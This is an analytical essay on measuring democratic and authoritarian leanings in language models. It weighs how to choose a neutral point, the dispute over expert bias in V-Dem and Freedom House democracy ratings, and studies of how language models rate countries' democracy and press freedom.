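Merging closed and electoral autocracies under one label can hide large differences between models. Regimes of the World listed 35 closed and 57 electoral autocracies in 2025. In an invented example, one model rates every autocrat at −0.05 on the FavScore scale, while another rates the leaders of closed autocracies at −0.30 and those of electoral autocracies at +0.10. Both average −0.05 over the whole group, so they look identical under the merged label. Yet the second model rates leaders of autocracies that hold multiparty elections 0.40 higher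 than leaders of those that don't, more than twice the average gap of 0.17 that the study found in English between democratic and authoritarian leaders. Publishing the averages for all four regime types would reveal such a difference and let readers check whether the main result holds if the line between democracy and autocracy moves.

### Where neutral lies

Saying that a model leans one way requires a neutral point as well as a scale. The F-scale offers at least two candidates.

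The midpoint that Piedrahita and colleagues chose, 3.5, depends only on the answer scale. Making the statements more extreme would lower nearly everyone's score without changing the midpoint.

The other candidate is the human average. Adorno and his co-authors reported an average of about 3.84 for the Americans they tested, but they scored the six possible answers as 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 and kept 4 for skipped questions. Each agreement therefore earned one point more than it does on the newer scale from 1 to 6. If between 40 and 50 per cent of the answers were agreements, the average on the newer scale would be about 3.3 to 3.4, just on the democratic side, whereas an unadjusted 3.84 would be slightly on the authoritarian side. The respondents were also not a random sample of Americans, and attitudes to sex and obedience have changed a great deal since the 1940s, so scoring below their average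 is a weak sign of being democratic.

*AuAu* measures how often a model gives an authoritarian answer, regardless of how strongly, and takes zero as its reference point. It argues that a respondent who is not authoritarian would disagree with every authoritarian statement and agree with every reversed one. A model answering at random would score 44.7 per cent on the questionnaires. The figure is below 50 because some of the scales have a neutral option, so two of five possible answers count as authoritarian on a five-point scale, compared with three of six on a six-point one. Several models scored between 18 and 33 per cent when choosing from fixed options. These models lean away from authoritarianism relative to chance, but relative to zero they show what the paper calls substantial authoritarian endorsement.

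The method of counting can also change the result. The table below shows two invented sets of answers to the F-scale's 30 statements, each judged against three neutral points. Chance is 50 per cent here because the F-scale has six options.

| Answers | Average | Share of agreement | Against the midpoint of 3.5 | Against chance | Against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild agreement with 20 statements, strong disagreement with 10 | 3.0 | 67% | Democratic | Authoritarian | Authoritarian |
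| Strong agreement with 12 statements, mild disagreement with 18 | 4.2 | 40% | Authoritarian | Democratic | Authoritarian |

None of the three is simply the correct neutral point. The midpoint and chance are easy to calculate but have no political meaning. Zero has a political meaning, but it is an ideal that many committed democrats would fall short of. A human average from a recent, representative survey would be informative, but it would show what is usual rather than what is neutral. Claiming that a model "is authoritarian" requires a neutral point, but comparing the scores of two models, or of one model in two languages, does not.

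### Whether a democratic lean is a bias

A gap of zero on the leader test means that a model rates democratic and authoritarian leaders alike, which can be a mistake even though it looks neutral. If autocrats break more promises on average, an accurate model will rate them lower on the question about keeping promises. "Bias" can mean systematic error, which requires a right answer, or it can mean taking sides, which a model can do without being wrong about any fact.

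Researchers use the word "bias" in different ways. Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik put "Democratic and Autocratic Biases" in their subtitle, as if the two were equivalent. Piedrahita and colleagues also refer to political biases, but their project's website lists the study under "Democracy Defense". *AuAu* calls for audits that detect and reduce authoritarian tendencies but proposes none for democratic ones.

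There are serious reasons to call a democratic lean a bias. People under every kind of government use language models, but a few companies, mostly in two countries, decide how those models answer. A user who supports the monarchy in Jordan did not ask an American developer to correct that view. The scale used to measure the lean can also be parochial. *AuAu* acknowledges that its judgements of what counts as authoritarian reflect a Western standpoint, and that people from elsewhere might reach different conclusions. Munck and colleagues agree that some democracy datasets have wrongly treated particular Western institutions as universal standards.

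Munck and colleagues add, however, that if each society may define democracy in its own way, no standard remains for comparing countries. That supports using a common standard for measurement, but it doesn't show that a model ought to favour whatever scores well on it. A better argument for that preference is that a government voters can remove leaves its opponents, monarchists included, free to argue for something else and try again, while a government nobody can remove does not. A model that tried to be neutral by supporting both equally would be treating the freedom to disagree as one more opinion. Przeworski's argument that contested elections let hostile camps avoid fighting also supports this preference, and it does not depend on Western tastes.

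These arguments justify a model only in favouring elections that the government can lose and in opposing the jailing of rivals. They don't justify treating every democratic-sounding answer on a questionnaire as correct, because democrats disagree about tradition, discipline and sexual morality. *AuAu*'s reference point of zero is therefore much easier to defend for authoritarian aggression and submission than for conventionalism. A devout traditionalist who votes and accepts losing elections would score above zero on conventionalism, and so would a model that gave the same answers.

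## Bias in the experts who rate countries

The fourth premise behind a single score is that the raters are unbiased. The country labels in Piedrahita and colleagues' leader test depend largely on the judgement of V-Dem's experts. The best evidence about those experts comes from a dispute over whether democracy is declining around the world.

### Factual indicators and expert ratings

The average country's scores from V-Dem and Freedom House rose substantially in the 1990s, then slipped during the 2010s. Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, asked whether the same decline appears in facts that need little judgement. They call an indicator objective if qualified people with the same information would give the same answer, as they would about whether a governing party lost an election. V-Dem's question about whether an election was "free and fair" requires more judgement,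 because experts must decide, for example, whether irregularities were "largely unintentional". Five to ten experts usually answer each V-Dem question about a country, and a typical expert's rating is almost a full point from the average on a scale of four or five points.

Little and Meng focused on elections. Leaders who ban parties or control the press usually do so to stay in office, so a serious decline in democracy should make governments harder to vote out.

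| Indicator | Trend |
|---|---|
| Governing party loses an election | More common from 1980 to 2000, no clear trend since |
| Winners' share of votes and seats | Generally falling since 1980 |
| Multiparty competition, on an index from 0 to 1 | Up from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s, then stable |
| Constitutional term limits | More common after the Cold War, then stable |
| Leaders trying to evade term limits | 60 attempts in 234 cases from 2000 to 2018, no clear trend |
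| Journalists jailed for their work | Rising since about 2000 |
| Journalists murdered for their work | Falling since about 2008 |

Only the jailing of journalists clearly got worse. Little and Meng also averaged twelve indicators, leaving out the figures on journalists and on evading term limits. This average kept rising slowly after 2000, while the expert-based scores dipped. When they weighted countries by population, the average fell from about 2018, but that fall depended heavily on India and China. They accept that democracy has declined in some countries, such as Hungary and Venezuela, but conclude that the evidence does not justify claims of a major worldwide decline.

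They consider two explanations for the mismatch. One is that leaders have switched to subtler methods, which experts notice and election results miss. Little and Meng doubt this, because leaders who had become better at subtle manipulation should be winning more often. The other is that experts have become harsher. In their model,

change in average score = real change in democracy + change in shared bias

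A constant bias cancels out in this equation. If experts had always rated every country 0.1 too low, the trend would still be right. Only a bias that changes over time can create a false trend. Little and Meng suggest several reasons the bias might have grown. Mobile phones and social media make abuses easier to see, press coverage of "democratic backsliding" rose steeply in the 2010s, and experts worried about the United States may look for the same pattern elsewhere.

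Polity's scores for the United States suggest how much rating standards can change. Polity cut the American score from 10 to 8 after Donald Trump's election in 2016 and to 5 in 2020, which was level with Somalia and Haiti and lower than its scores for the United States during segregation.

### V-Dem's reply

V-Dem researchers Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024) replied in the same journal with *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, which argues that Little and Meng's index measures something other than democracy as most scholars understand it. Among countries that score below 0.4 on V-Dem's electoral democracy index, the two indices correlate at 0.56. At 0.4 and above, the correlation is only 0.16, so either index accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in the other.

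Little and Meng's index can be misleading. China scores 0.50 in 1980, a perfect 1.00 from 1982 to 2017 and 0.75 from 2018. The changes come entirely from China's adoption of term limits in its 1982 constitution and their removal under Xi Jinping. In 1989, when the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square, China had a perfect score, compared with 0.10 on V-Dem's index. Only four of the twelve indicators had data for China, and all four are easy to score well on. Turkey's highest score is for 1980, the year of a military coup. Data are also missing more often for countries whose V-Dem scores are falling, which makes a decline harder to detect.

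Knutsen and colleagues add that "objective" indicators contain hidden judgements, such as which round of an election to count or how to treat independents who later join a party. In one of the datasets that Little and Meng used, two coders working separately agreed on 83 per cent of cases on average, and on as few as 58 per cent for some questions. Even perfect agreement would not make an indicator valid. For example, coders could easily agree on whether a country has "Democratic" in its name, but this indicator would raise North Korea's score.

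V-Dem's defenders give several reasons to trust its experts. In the main survey, experts answer narrow questions with predefined answers, for instance about election violence, rather than scoring "democracy" as a whole. General pessimism would move the electoral index much only if it affected most experts' answers to many separate questions. V-Dem also uses a statistical model designed to account for differences between raters.

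### What the rater model can and cannot correct

In an invented example, two experts, Ana and Ben, rate media freedom in the same country on V-Dem's scale from 0 to 4.

| | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The model assumes that the country has a true level of media freedom, which nobody observes directly, and that each expert has their own way of turning that level into a number. Because Ben always scores one point below Ana, the model infers that Ben is the harsher rater and treats Ben's 2 as equivalent to Ana's 3. The country's estimate therefore doesn't depend on which of them V-Dem recruited.

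The model then estimates how reliable each expert is and gives less weight to an expert whose ratings tend to go up when everyone else's go down. It also gives a range around each estimate, which is generally wider where experts disagree more.

In 2020, Ana and Ben both lower their ratings by one point. The press may have become less free, or they may have read the same alarming articles and tightened their standards. Either explanation would produce the same table. The model assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time, so it attributes the whole drop to a change in the country.

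The model's other features don't correct this problem and can make it worse. Ana and Ben agree about the drop, so the range around the estimate stays narrow. If a third expert, Carla, had kept to the old standard and still answered 3, the model might treat Carla as unreliable. Knutsen and colleagues acknowledge that the model probably couldn't adjust if all the experts on a country became stricter together.

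To separate the two explanations, researchers need something that stays fixed while standards change. Since 2020, V-Dem has asked newly recruited experts to rate selected dates going back to 1900 as well as recent years, which should give them a longer perspective. Little and Meng point to Christopher Fariss's research on human rights, which used facts unaffected by changing standards to estimate how much harsher raters had become. V-Dem could also ask the same experts to rate the same fictional countries every few years, since the experts' standards must have changed if those ratings fell.

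### Indirect evidence of a shared bias

Knutsen and colleagues looked for signs that the experts had grown more pessimistic. If pessimism had affected all ratings equally, scores should have fallen nearly everywhere. But between 2012 and 2022 the electoral index fell clearly in 32 countries, rose clearly in 11 and showed no clear change in more than 100. Where it fell, freedom of expression and civil society usually declined more than elections did. This is good evidence against a uniform bias, but weaker evidence against one that follows the news and so mainly affects the countries and subjects journalists cover.

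They also checked whether experts had lowered their own earlier ratings. Fewer than 1.4 per cent of experts had changed any of their scores on the questions behind the electoral index, and those who had were not consistently more negative. But an expert whose standards had risen might apply them only to the new year, so this test could miss the bias.

Little and Meng replied in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They note that none of their critics disputed the finding about elections, and that none of the tests directly examined a shared bias that changes over time. They find it odd that V-Dem's researchers criticize the distinction between objective and subjective indicators, because V-Dem's own codebook separates "factual" variables from those that country experts rate, and its model allows for error only in those ratings. They also repeat that their index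 was never meant to score individual countries. This is a fair answer to the complaint that China's level is too high, since a constant error would not affect a trend, but it doesn't address China's jump from 0.50 to 1.00 in 1982, which is an error in the trend itself.

Little and Meng's best question is why leaders who are supposedly weakening rights and courts don't stay in power longer. They suggest that voters may be punishing these leaders. If so, democracy could be under heavier attack while elections still remove leaders, and both sides of the dispute would be partly right.

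### An experiment on 334 experts

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested more directly whether pessimism about the world affects what experts think of the countries they know. They added a short survey to V-Dem's 2024 round, and 334 experts completed it, about 20 per cent of those eligible. It asked, in random order, how democracy had changed over the past decade worldwide and in the expert's main country. If pessimism about the world affects experts' views of individual countries, those asked about the world first should be more pessimistic about their main country.

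The survey also included a question about the quality of the country's restaurants, which should have nothing to do with democracy. The table shows the average answers on a scale where 0 means a substantial decline, 0.5 no change and 1 a substantial improvement.

| Subject | Country questions first | World question first | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy in the expert's country | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
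| Restaurants in the expert's country | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

The difference for restaurants is statistically significant, but the difference for democracy could easily be due to chance. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that a reminder of the state of the world can worsen experts' mood, but that this mood does not affect their judgments of the subject they know best.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The effect on restaurants was not significantly larger than the effect on democracy, so the experiment doesn't show that experts treated the two subjects differently. It was also too small to rule out a modest effect. The researchers calculated that it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05. 88 per cent of the experts already believed that democracy had declined worldwide, so they learned nothing new from the question.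 Little and Meng worry that experts' standards drift over years of bad news, and changing the order of questions can hardly reproduce that.

The researchers are insiders too. V-Dem published their paper, and most of them had signed the reply to Little and Meng. To their credit, they registered the main analyses in advance and asked Little and Meng to comment on the design.

The study also analyzed the experts' actual V-Dem ratings. Experts who were more pessimistic about the world recorded larger declines between 2012 and 2023 than other experts on the same country, although their view of that country's own trend was a better predictor of the change they recorded. For questions in the liberal democracy index, Marquardt and colleagues estimate an average change of −0.03, on a scale where the largest possible fall is −1. If the experts had been as optimistic about the world as they were pessimistic,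 the estimate would be +0.04.

Marquardt and colleagues call this effect small, which is true for any one country but not for the world average. Experts with neutral views would fall about halfway between the two figures, so they would have recorded almost no change. However, the margins of error are wide, and the influence may run the other way, since an expert who sees democracy collapsing at home may well assume that it is collapsing elsewhere too.

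### Objectivity without an independent check

Researchers have no independent record to check the ratings against, so they need another way to judge whether the ratings are objective. In *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, the philosopher Sharon Crasnow (2025) explains that "objective" can mean that a person is detached, that a method is reliable, or that a description is true of the world. Little and Meng doubt that V-Dem's experts are detached, and V-Dem answers by describing its methods. Crasnow thinks neither the experts' detachment nor V-Dem's methods are enough to establish whether the scores describe democracy correctly.

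Crasnow suggests that measures of democracy improve in a similar way to thermometers. The first people to build a thermometer had no accurate one to check it against. They began with the feeling of hot and cold, built instruments that roughly agreed with it, and then used the instruments to correct the feeling. On her account, a measure of democracy is objective to the extent that it fits with theories of democracy, research results and successful practical use. For example, many political scientists believe that democracies do not fight one another. Anyone proposing a new measure that classed two warring countries as democracies would need to explain convincingly why that generalisation had failed.

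One objection is that beliefs can fit together and all be wrong. If theorists, experts and the officials who use the ratings share an outlook, their agreement cannot reveal a mistake they all make. Crasnow's account still makes it reasonable to keep using expert ratings while checking them in several ways, but she says it neither vindicates V-Dem nor settles whether democracy is declining.

### The decline as of 2026

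In the 2026 democracy report, Nord and colleagues put the average country's liberal democracy score 10 per cent below its 2012 peak of 0.41, back at its 1995 level. The fall has been statistically significant since 2020. Weighted by population, the average is 30 per cent below its 2003 peak and back at its 1978 level. Forty-four countries are becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic.

A statistically significant fall doesn't rebut Little and Meng's argument, because significance tests account for disagreement among experts but not for a bias they share. The fall in the country average is ten per cent of 0.41, or about 0.04, so a shared error of that size on the scale from 0 to 1 would be enough to produce all of it. For comparison, Little and Meng calculate that rating ten of the world's roughly 200 countries too low by a fifth of the scale would lower the average by only 0.01.

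A small shared bias could not explain the large falls in some countries' scores or the rises in others. Most of Little and Meng's figures stop around 2020, so they can't rule out a more recent decline. V-Dem's score for the US legislature's power to constrain the president fell by about a third in 2025, while the scores for American elections stayed stable, so election results alone would not have shown the change. The United States is no longer classed as a liberal democracy, although it would still count as democratic if the four regime types were merged into two.

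There is therefore strong evidence that democracy has declined in a number of countries, several of them very large. It is much less certain how far it has declined in the average country.

### Experts at home and abroad

A constant bias can put a country in the wrong category, even though it can't create a false trend. The rater's nationality may be one source of bias. For *National Identity and Democracy Ratings* (2024), Bush and Platas asked Ugandan and foreign specialists in 2019 to rate Uganda using Freedom House's 25 questions. Of the 220 people they invited, 118 answered at least some of the questions. Uganda holds contested elections, but the same president has won them all since the 1980s, so informed people can easily disagree about how democratic it is.

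The Ugandan experts rated Uganda about 11 points higher out of 100 than the foreign experts did. The foreigners' average was on the border between Not Free and Partly Free, while the Ugandans' average was well within Partly Free. Such a gap can affect whether a country qualifies for aid. One American aid programme requires at least 25 points for civil liberties, and Uganda barely passed with 26 from the foreign experts but got 34 from the Ugandans.

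National pride is only one possible explanation for the Ugandans' higher scores for Uganda. They also followed more Ugandan news sources and knew more about the country's politics than the foreigners did. Bush and Platas asked both groups to rate, from 0 to 4, how free an imaginary voter's country was. The voter planned to vote for an opposition party that had campaigned freely. The foreigners' average rating was 3.3 and the Ugandans' was 2.5. The Ugandans rated this example more strictly, so general leniency doesn't explain their higher scores for Uganda.

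Bush and Platas then compared national and foreign raters in V-Dem's data on 71 questions that call for judgement. Among experts rating the same country, nationals were more favourable on 43 questions, less favourable on 14 and not significantly different on the other 14. Experts also gave their main country a single overall score for democracy, and these scores did not differ significantly between nationals and foreigners rating the same country. Nationals tended to be more generous than foreigners in rich countries and slightly harsher in poor ones.

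The study shows that two groups of experts answering the same questions about the same country can score it differently. It cannot show which group is biased, because nobody knows Uganda's true score. Freedom House discusses draft scores at review meetings, which might narrow such a gap. If an index relies mainly on one group, its publisher should report which one.

### Freedom House and America's friends

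Critics have long suspected Freedom House of favouring American allies. *Testing for a Political Bias in Freedom House Democracy Scores* compares its ratings with those of other indices and checks whether the differences are related to each country's relations with the United States. It finds a substantial bias towards countries friendly to the United States before 1989. From 1989 on, the evidence is less consistent and suggests a smaller bias.

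Freedom House rated America's friends more favorably than other indices did, and the gap shrank as the Cold War ended. The gap alone doesn't show which ratings were wrong, but political bias at Freedom House is the more likely explanation. If the other indices were too harsh instead, it would be an odd coincidence that they were harshest on America's friends and became less so over the same period.

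Freedom House's procedure has also changed. According to Freedom House, the academic Raymond Gastil developed the method for its annual survey, which was launched in 1972. The 2022 edition involved 128 analysts and 50 advisers. With so many people involved, one person's politics can't easily decide a score, but scores can still reflect an outlook that most of them share.

Wide use by governments and scholars is little evidence that the ratings are unbiased. Bush's *Politics of Rating Freedom* (2017) argues that ratings carry most authority with people who already share the raters' ideas, and with weaker parties who depend on powerful users of the ratings. Bush and Platas found something similar when they asked professional users of ratings which scores for Uganda they trusted. Non-Ugandans trusted Freedom House and the foreign experts more than the Ugandan experts, while Ugandans trusted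 the Ugandan experts more than Freedom House.

### India's objections

India has contested its ratings more thoroughly than most countries. In 2021, Freedom House downgraded it to Partly Free and V-Dem classed it as an electoral autocracy. The foreign minister dismissed such assessments, but openDemocracy reports that the government had spent the previous year tracking the rankings and trying to counter them.

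Sanyal and Arora (2022) make the Indian case most fully in *Why India Does Poorly on Global Perception Indices*. Both worked for the prime minister's Economic Advisory Council, although the paper carries a note that the government does not endorse it. They explain that the indices feed into World Bank indicators, which account for 18 to 20 per cent of a country's credit rating. A few anonymous experts may therefore affect what India pays to borrow.

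One complaint is that V-Dem gives India today the same label as India during the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when Indira Gandhi's government jailed opponents and censored the press. Open Magazine's *A Flawed Measure of Democracy* argues that this is absurd. But countries in the same category can have quite different scores, so the comparison is poor evidence that the label is wrong.

Sanyal and Arora also object that India scores zero on V-Dem's measure of referendums, below Cuba and Belarus. This criticism of the measure has some merit, since a huge country may have good reasons not to hold referendums. But referendums are not among the five components of the electoral index, so India's zero did not contribute to its classification as an electoral autocracy.

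A more serious objection concerns how Freedom House justifies changing a score. In its report, Freedom House criticised village councils that issue edicts discriminating against women and minorities. Sanyal and Arora reply that Freedom House doesn't explain how the problem had got worse. They are right that an old problem can justify a low score, but not a reduction in the score. But Freedom House lowered India's score on ten of its 25 questions between 2018 and 2022, and one weak example doesn't discredit all ten reductions.

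Their most important evidence is which V-Dem components fell as India's electoral index dropped from 0.695 to 0.444 between 2013 and 2021. India's scores for suffrage and elected officials, which rest on facts, stayed high. The three components that rely on experts all fell: clean elections from 0.79 to 0.55, freedom of expression from 0.88 to 0.60, and freedom of association from 0.86 to 0.72.

Little and Meng's theory predicts this pattern. The same pattern would appear if a government kept holding elections while putting pressure on journalists and critics, because people would keep the right to vote but lose press freedom. The size of the fall helps to choose between the two explanations. India's score fell by 0.25, far more than a worldwide pessimism of a few hundredths could explain, so a critic would need to show that experts on India in particular had become biased.

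Little and Meng say in their rejoinder that they are not trying to show that any individual country has the wrong score. Open Magazine cites them to dismiss India's rating and claims that only expert bias could explain it, which Little and Meng do not argue.

Sanyal and Arora want the World Bank to demand more openness about who the experts are, and want Indian institutes to produce their own indices. V-Dem publishes every expert's ratings but withholds names, because some governments might punish an expert for an unfavourable score. *Why India's Democracy Is Dying*, in the *Journal of Democracy*, compares regime ratings to interest rates, which a central bank should set independently of the government. That is a good argument against letting governments grade themselves, but it doesn't show that independent raters are accurate. Competing indices with different raters would be a useful check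 on their accuracy.

### How biased labels would affect the leader test

The effect of expert bias on a model's score depends on how many leaders it puts in the wrong group. India's score of 0.444 is not far below the cut-off of 0.5, so a modest correction could move Narendra Modi into the democratic group. This would hardly affect the result, because the test has about 175 labelled leaders, roughly half in each group. Even if a model gave Modi a very high FavScore of +0.5, the move would widen a typical English gap of 0.17 by only about 0.01.

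Suppose instead that harsh experts had wrongly counted ten democracies among the 88 autocracies, and that a model rated those ten countries' leaders like other democratic leaders. The average for the "authoritarian" group would move about 11 per cent of the way towards the democratic average, so a true gap of 0.19 would appear as 0.17. Such errors make a model's preference for democratic leaders look weaker than it is, but can't create a preference where none exists.

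A mistake shared by the experts and the model would be worse. Both learn about distant countries partly from the international press. If hostile coverage of a government led experts to rate the country too low and a model to rate its leader too low, the matching errors would look like a preference for democracy. Correcting for harsh and lenient raters would not remove the experts' error, because it comes from what they read.

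Researchers could check for bias in V-Dem's experts by repeating the analysis with labels that depend mainly on factual rules, such as those of Boix, Miller and Rosato, whose classification runs to 2020. They would not need to question the models again. They could also leave out the countries in V-Dem's grey zone. If the gap stayed about the same under both changes, such bias would be an unlikely explanation for it.

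## Language models as raters of countries and of other models' answers

These tests depend on ratings from language models as well as from V-Dem's experts. A judge model gives an explicit rating when it labels a role model as democratic or authoritarian. A model that answers questions about a president is also rating, though less visibly, since its answers probably draw on what it has learned about the president's country. The premise that the raters are unbiased therefore has to hold for language models too.

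### Two models answer V-Dem's questions

Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, tested whether a language model could do the work of V-Dem's experts. They gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 V-Dem's questions and answer scales and asked them to score each country for 2023. The published paper covers 171 countries and 53 questions, all of which call for judgement, such as how biased the media are against the opposition. V-Dem released its 2023 scores after both models' training data ended, so neither model could have copied them. The exercise cost less than €150, while paying people to do it would probably have cost tens of thousands.

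For each country, Weidmann and colleagues correlated each model's scores on all the questions with V-Dem's. The correlation averaged 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama. These figures measure how well a model can tell a country's stronger institutions from its weaker ones, not how well it ranks countries. They may also be slightly too high, because some of V-Dem's scales end at 3 and others at 4. In a country that does well on everything, any rater will give higher numbers on the longer scales.

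The models differed more in how high they scored countries. GPT-4o's scores were 0.28 points below V-Dem's on average, and were lower than the experts' for about 80 per cent of countries. Llama's scores were 0.5 points above V-Dem's on average, which is a lot on scales with only four or five answers, and were higher than the experts' for 97 per cent of countries.

Both models' scores were close to V-Dem's for countries on which the experts agree, and differed more as the experts disagreed more. In the preprint, the typical spread among experts was about 0.25 points for Switzerland and Denmark but about 1.25 for Rwanda and Libya. Experts tend to disagree more about poorer and less democratic countries, so the models are least helpful for the countries where V-Dem could most use help. Llama's tendency to score higher than V-Dem also disproportionately affected the less democratic countries,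 which would make the gap between autocracies and democracies smaller in its ratings than in V-Dem's.

Llama's ratings of El Salvador were too generous even on questions whose answers should be easy to find, such as whether the government bans parties. For Niger, its ratings were close to V-Dem's, while GPT-4o's were too harsh across the board.

Averaging the two models' scores reduced the difference from V-Dem to about 0.1 ((0.50 − 0.28) / 2 = 0.11), but only because one model's scores were lower than V-Dem's and the other's were higher. Weidmann and colleagues point out that a researcher would have to know the direction of each model's error in advance, which requires comparing its scores with those of human experts.

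### Newer models and the risk of recall

In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) repeated the exercise in autumn 2026 with three newer models. JEV, from the company TypeSafe, returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. GPT-6 Luna is a low-cost OpenAI model, and Qwen3.8-27B is a fairly small model that anyone can download. The table includes Denney and DiGiuseppe's recalculated figures for the two older models.

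| Model | Average correlation with V-Dem | Average difference from V-Dem | Same score as V-Dem | Same score, where V-Dem's score had changed since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 0.68 | −0.16 | 54% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.63 | −0.09 | 52% | 38% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.59 | −0.17 | 51% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | −0.28 | 49% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.50 | +0.50 | 46% | 29% |

All three newer models are somewhat harsher than the experts, so averaging their scores would not cancel the error. Their correlations are not much better than GPT-4o's. However, none of the three is among the strongest models of 2026, and GPT-6 Luna and Qwen answered without reasoning first.

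Even these results may be too favourable. V-Dem published its 2023 scores before the newer models were trained, so the models may partly be recalling them. The last column of the table covers 877 scores that help test this. A model that had memorised the 2023 scores would do as well on these 877 as on the rest, and much better than GPT-4o, which could not have seen them. The newer models do worse on the 877 than on the rest, and not much better than GPT-4o, so they have probably not memorised the 2023 scores.

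The models may still rely on a country's general reputation or on older ratings, which lag behind events. Close calls could also explain the low figures. A score changes when V-Dem's estimate crosses the boundary between two answers, so many of the changed scores must be near a boundary, where any rater could miss them. Counting how often a model's wrong answer matches the 2022 score would help separate the two explanations.

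*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) also found that models track changes less well than levels. Songhori had four models score the power of the state and of civil society in twelve countries for each decade, mostly over a century or more. For China, the civil society scores had a rank correlation of 0.89 with V-Dem's index, but the changes from one decade to the next correlated at only 0.66. For France, the figures were 0.87 and 0.40. Songhori thinks V-Dem's data are almost certainly in the models' training text, and therefore treats the agreement as consistency with expert opinion rather than proof of accuracy.

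A model's stated confidence may not show when it is wrong. On the V-Dem questions, GPT-6 Luna gave its chosen answer an average probability of 91 per cent but matched V-Dem only 52 per cent of the time. JEV's probabilities were much closer to how often it agreed with V-Dem.

### Press freedom and the home country

In both V-Dem studies, each model's errors ran mostly in one direction. Ratings of press freedom suggest that errors also depend on where a model comes from. Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, asked six models to rate press freedom in 180 countries and compared the answers with the World Press Freedom Index, published by Reporters Without Borders. Every model rated most countries as less free than the index does, from 71 per cent of countries for DeepSeek to 97 per cent for ChatGPT. The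 average shortfall was about 6 points out of 100 for DeepSeek and 17 for ChatGPT.

The shortfall was largest for the countries with the freest press. Loaiza and colleagues suggest that journalists in these countries write freely about threats to their own freedom, which adds criticism to the training text, while censors elsewhere suppress it. A model that avoided very high scores would produce much the same pattern. This pattern differs from the V-Dem results, in which models came closest to the experts on wealthy democracies, so a correction based on one index may not work for another.

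Loaiza and colleagues then compared each model's rating of its home country with the rating predicted from its treatment of other countries. Five of the six models, all but France's Mistral, rated their home country higher than predicted. The difference was about 11 points for DeepSeek and 9 for Qwen (China), 8 to 10 for ChatGPT and Gemini (United States), and 2 for Falcon (United Arab Emirates). A model can favour its home country in this relative sense and still rate it below the index, but DeepSeek rated China nearly 20 points above the index.

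Because each model has only one home country, the researchers cannot easily rule out that the country is unusual in some other way. But Gemini and Falcon rated China lower than expected, so the Chinese models' high ratings of China do not seem to come from an error that all models share. The researchers used only one benchmark and did not systematically vary their prompts.

### Believing a country democratic and preferring democracy

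DeepSeek's rating of China does not show that the model favours censorship. The model may have learned from text that seldom mentions censorship, in which case it has a mistaken belief, meaning here the factual assessment it gives when asked directly. Or its developers may have trained it to give favourable answers about China, in which case its answers about the Chinese press may differ in another context.

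The leader test can easily conflate what a model believes about a country with the kind of government it prefers. V-Dem classes El Salvador as an electoral autocracy, and Llama 3.1 rated it too generously. Suppose a model favours democracy but wrongly believes that El Salvador's courts, press and opposition are all healthy. If it praises President Nayib Bukele for leading a thriving democracy, the test counts this as approval of an authoritarian leader. The table shows all four combinations of belief and preference for a leader of an autocracy, assuming that the model rates the leader only on its view of the regime.

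| The model believes the country is | The model prefers | Its rating of the leader | How the leader test counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An autocracy (correct) | Democracy | Unfavourable | Democratic |
| A democracy (mistaken) | Democracy | Favourable | Authoritarian |
| An autocracy (correct) | Autocracy | Favourable | Authoritarian |
| A democracy (mistaken) | Autocracy | Unfavourable | Democratic |

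Every mistaken belief reverses the result. If a model misjudges a share e of the countries in each group, then

measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

where the true gap is the difference between its ratings of leaders it believes to be democratic and leaders it believes to be authoritarian. With one country in ten misjudged, a true gap of 0.21 would appear as 0.17, the average that Piedrahita and colleagues found in English. If the share misjudged rose to 24 per cent in Mandarin, the measured gap would fall to 0.11, which is the average they found in Mandarin. The whole narrowing could therefore come from worse knowledge of other countries' politics, with no change in preference.

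Nobody has shown that models misjudge that many more countries in Mandarin. Researchers could test this by asking each model, in both languages, whether voters in each country can remove their government, and then grouping the leaders by the model's answers as well as by V-Dem's labels. If the gap were equally wide in both languages under the model's own grouping, that would suggest that the narrowing comes from the model's beliefs about the countries.

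A model's ratings of countries are not the same as its preferences. Weidmann and colleagues speak of the models' political "attitudes", but GPT-4o's low scores for countries do not suggest that it dislikes democracy, since a committed democrat with high standards might score them just as low.

### Checking a judge model

Judge models raise a similar problem, because their errors become part of another model's score. In the role-model test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classified more than 12,000 different people. To check its work, Piedrahita and colleagues had two annotators review a random sample of 100 classified figures. The annotators agreed with each other on 91 per cent, or 94 per cent excluding people whom one of them considered impossible to classify. They found the judge's labels consistent and plausible.

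The 91 per cent measures agreement between the annotators, not the judge's accuracy. If the annotators could see the judge's label and reasoning while they worked, these may have influenced them. A sample of 100 is enough to catch a judge that is often wrong, but not to measure a small slant, especially one that affects only a few countries.

For the second check, the researchers had Llama 4, DeepSeek V3 and a version of Qwen3-235B classify a tenth of the figures. Their agreement with Gemini had a kappa of about 0.80. Kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

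kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges each call 36 per cent of the figures authoritarian and the rest democratic, they would agree on about 54 per cent by chance (0.36² + 0.64² ≈ 0.54). A kappa of 0.80 then means that they agree on about 91 per cent. The researchers ran the check mainly to detect whether Gemini favours its own answers, and they found no slant in either direction.

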